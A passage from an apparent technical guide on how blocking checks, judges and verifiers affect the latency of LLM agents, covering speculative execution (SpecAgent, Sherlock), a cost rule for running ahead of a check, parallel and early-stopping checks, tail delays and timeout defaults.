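The safe timing for a check depends on whether the shop can undo the action. *POLAR* (2026) explains that classical planning counts an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. An edit to a draft is reversible in this sense, so the agent can keep working while a check reads it. A payment to a customer or a sent email needs a blocking check. The shop could ask for its money back, but the customer may refuse.

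Fareed applies a similar rule to *speculative execution*, which means starting a step before the agent knows that the step's input is right. He allows it only if the step changes nothing outside the system, repeating it with the right input overwrites the first result, or its effect waits in a queue until a check passes. This rules out speculating on any step that immediately sends an email or charges a card, however much time it would save.

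A queue can hide much of a blocking check's delay. If the agent writes the email before it edits the sheet, the judge can read the email while the agent works on the sheet. Software sends the email once the judge passes it, so the customer gets it after 18.5 seconds instead of 23.5, but the formula test ends 6 seconds later than before. This is harder to do in a live chat. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that checks on a request can often run before or alongside the main model, but checks on a reply may have to hold back its text.

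SpecAgent also uses reversibility to decide when to wait. The small model runs lookups immediately and continues until its next action would change something. It holds that action while the large model reviews the steps leading up to it, keeps those before the first mistake and replaces the mistaken step.

| Tasks | Average time, large model alone | Average time, SpecAgent | Success, large model alone | Success, SpecAgent |
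|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 305 s | 126 s | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 162 s | 88 s | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 307 s | 175 s | 15.2% | 10.5% |
| VitaBench, food delivery | 197 s | 135 s | 48.0% | 44.5% |

When the large model also reviewed replies to the customer, or every group of lookups, retail runs took 2.5 to 3 times as long and fewer succeeded. SpecAgent normally sends replies without a review. This is a weakness because nobody can take back a promise to a customer, so the shop should still hold emails that mention money.

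### Sherlock's speculative execution

Sherlock, the workflow system that Ro and colleagues built, extends this idea to slow model-based verifiers:

1. A node finishes, and Sherlock sends its output to the verifier and to the next nodes at the same time.
2. The next nodes run while the verifier works. Sherlock starts only nodes that should finish before the verifier does, and a team can also cap the cost of this work.
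3. The verifier returns its own version of the output, which may be the same as the original.
4. Sherlock measures how similar the two versions are. It uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the words that two texts share in the same order, and compares it with a threshold.
5. If the versions are similar enough, Sherlock keeps the later work. If not, it discards everything that depended on the original and reruns those nodes with the corrected output.

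Computing the similarity score takes under 0.05 seconds, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for asking a model whether the versions agree. The score works reasonably well for instructions and tool use, but no better than chance for code and maths, where a single changed character can matter. For those tasks, Sherlock rolls back by default.

The table shows how much sooner the workflow reached a verified result with speculation than when it waited for every verifier. Only the slowest 1% of runs take longer than the 99th percentile.

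| Tasks | Average | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection, instructions | 21.9% | 18.5% | 24.9% | 52.0% |
| OMEGA, maths | 30.6% | 41.1% | 34.7% | 5.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, code | 48.7% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 52.6% |

The headline figure of "up to 48.7%" is therefore the average for one benchmark. On that benchmark, the last node finished 62.9% sooner, but this helps only if someone can act on a result before the verifiers confirm it.

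The savings were large partly because a verifier could take up to 28.9 times as long as the call it checked, which left a lot of time for other work to run alongside it. Most verifiers also left 60% to 80% or more of outputs unchanged on instructions, code and maths. On tool use, some left only 10% to 13% unchanged, so Sherlock would have to discard most of the work it started early. Several of the verifier models also had their own GPUs, so they didn't compete with the agent for computing time.

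### When running ahead pays

Suppose a check and the next piece of work take a known time, and discarding that work takes a further *undo* time. The total is:

```
wait for the check:     check + next

run ahead:              max(check, next)        if the check accepts
                        check + undo + next     if the check rejects
```

Acceptance saves the shorter of the two times. Rejection loses only the undo time, because the agent would have had to do the next step after the check anyway. The larger loss is usually the tokens spent on discarded work. With *p* for the probability of rejection and *v* for the value of a second, running ahead pays if:

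```
(1 − p) × min(check, next) × v  >  p × (cost of discarded work + undo × v)
```

The probability of acceptance times the value of the waiting it saves must exceed the probability of rejection times the combined cost of the discarded work and the time needed to undo it.

For example, a judge takes 10 seconds to check the month's list of refunds. Drafting a summary from the list takes 8 seconds and uses 15,000 tokens, which cost 6 cents. The judge rejects 20% of lists, and discarding a draft takes 1 second. The shop values a second at 1 cent.

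| | Wait for the judge | Run ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time if the judge accepts | 18 s | 10 s |
| Time if the judge rejects | 18 s | 19 s |
| Average time | 18 s | 11.8 s |
| Average tokens discarded | 0 | 3,000 |

Running ahead saves 6.2 seconds, worth 6.2 cents, and wastes 1.2 cents of tokens, for a net gain of 5 cents. It would remain worthwhile up to a rejection rate of 53%. If a second were worth a tenth of a cent, that limit would be 12%, and the shop should wait for the judge. For an overnight job that nobody is waiting for, running ahead only wastes tokens.

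The rejection rate in this formula includes false rejects, so an overly strict judge makes speculation less attractive. The further the agent runs ahead, the more work a rejection discards. Ro and colleagues also count the resources used by verifiers that have already started on the discarded nodes.

Fareed's decision rule has the same form but omits the undo time. He suggests valuing each second at the pay of whoever is waiting, or about 2.8 cents for an analyst who earns $100 an hour. He tested the rule only on simulated numbers. The rule also assumes that early work doesn't slow down anything else, which may not hold on a team's own servers. Wang and colleagues tested another method, Speculative Actions, in which the large model still performs every step while the system guesses later ones in advance. Airline runs with this method took 666 seconds on average, more than twice as long as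 without speculation. Speculative Actions made more calls to the large model, and eight tasks shared the same servers, so queues probably explain part of the slowdown.

### Faster checks

A team can also shorten the checks by having a judge assess separate criteria in parallel, as Sauron's investigators do. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends parallel execution for independent checks that spend most of their time waiting for other services. Checks that alter the text can interfere with each other when they run in parallel. For instance, if one check removes card numbers from an email, another may read the email before or after the change.

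Some checks can stop early. In *LEAP* (2026), a draft model proposes several actions and a second model verifies them in parallel. The system reads the verdicts in order and cancels the remaining calls at the first mismatch, since any actions after a wrong step are useless. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets a verifier stop when it judges that more evidence is unlikely to change the outcome. This relies on the model's own judgment, so a team should confirm that it doesn't stop too soon.

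Reusing earlier reads saves time if they are still valid. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs a coding agent's tool calls early and validates each result before the agent uses it. In a sample of 4,010 results, all file reads and writes passed, as did 99% of read-only commands and 98% of tests. The system reran the rest. When a prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, a model provider can likewise reuse its processing of that text. SpecAgent's computation nearly doubled on VitaBench because its review and repair prompts began differently, so it could reuse little of this processing.

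Shorter answers reduce latency because models generate text slowly. Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for SpecAgent's reviews. A smaller model is not always faster. On a single consumer GPU, their small model took 109 seconds per task, while large models from cloud providers took 105 to 151. With that setup, SpecAgent reduced the cost of using the cloud models but saved almost no time with one and took longer with the other two.

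### The slowest cases

A check that is fast on average can still miss a deadline. An agent that runs five checks in parallel has to wait for the slowest. If each check finishes within 3 seconds in 95% of cases and their delays are independent, all five finish within 3 seconds only 77% of the time (0.95^5). Similarly, if an agent runs 20 blocking checks in sequence and each has an independent 1% chance of stalling, 18% of runs contain at least one stall.

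Most studies report only averages, such as VeriCUA's 97 seconds per run on AndroidWorld, which don't show how long the slowest runs take. In Sherlock's results on the maths tasks, speculation cut the median time by 41% but the 99th percentile by only 5.5%, so it would barely help a team with a strict deadline on such tasks.

Lagging database replicas are one cause of long delays. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a check that returns "unknown" can safely repeat its read, but each repeat adds to the delay.

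Every blocking check therefore needs a time limit. Claude Code's usual defaults are 30 seconds for a judge that makes a single call, 60 seconds for one that can use tools, and 600 seconds for a command such as a test suite. A test that hangs could hold up the agent for ten minutes unless the team sets a lower limit.

The team also has to decide what happens when a check doesn't finish in time. OpenAI recommends refusing sensitive cybersecurity actions if the review times out. The shop should likewise block a payment if its check times out and pass it to a clerk, but it can let the agent continue after editing a draft and check the draft later. A shorter time limit sends more cases to the clerk. If the judge takes more than 10 seconds on 2% of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds, a 10-second limit sends 20 refunds a day to the clerk, which costs $40.
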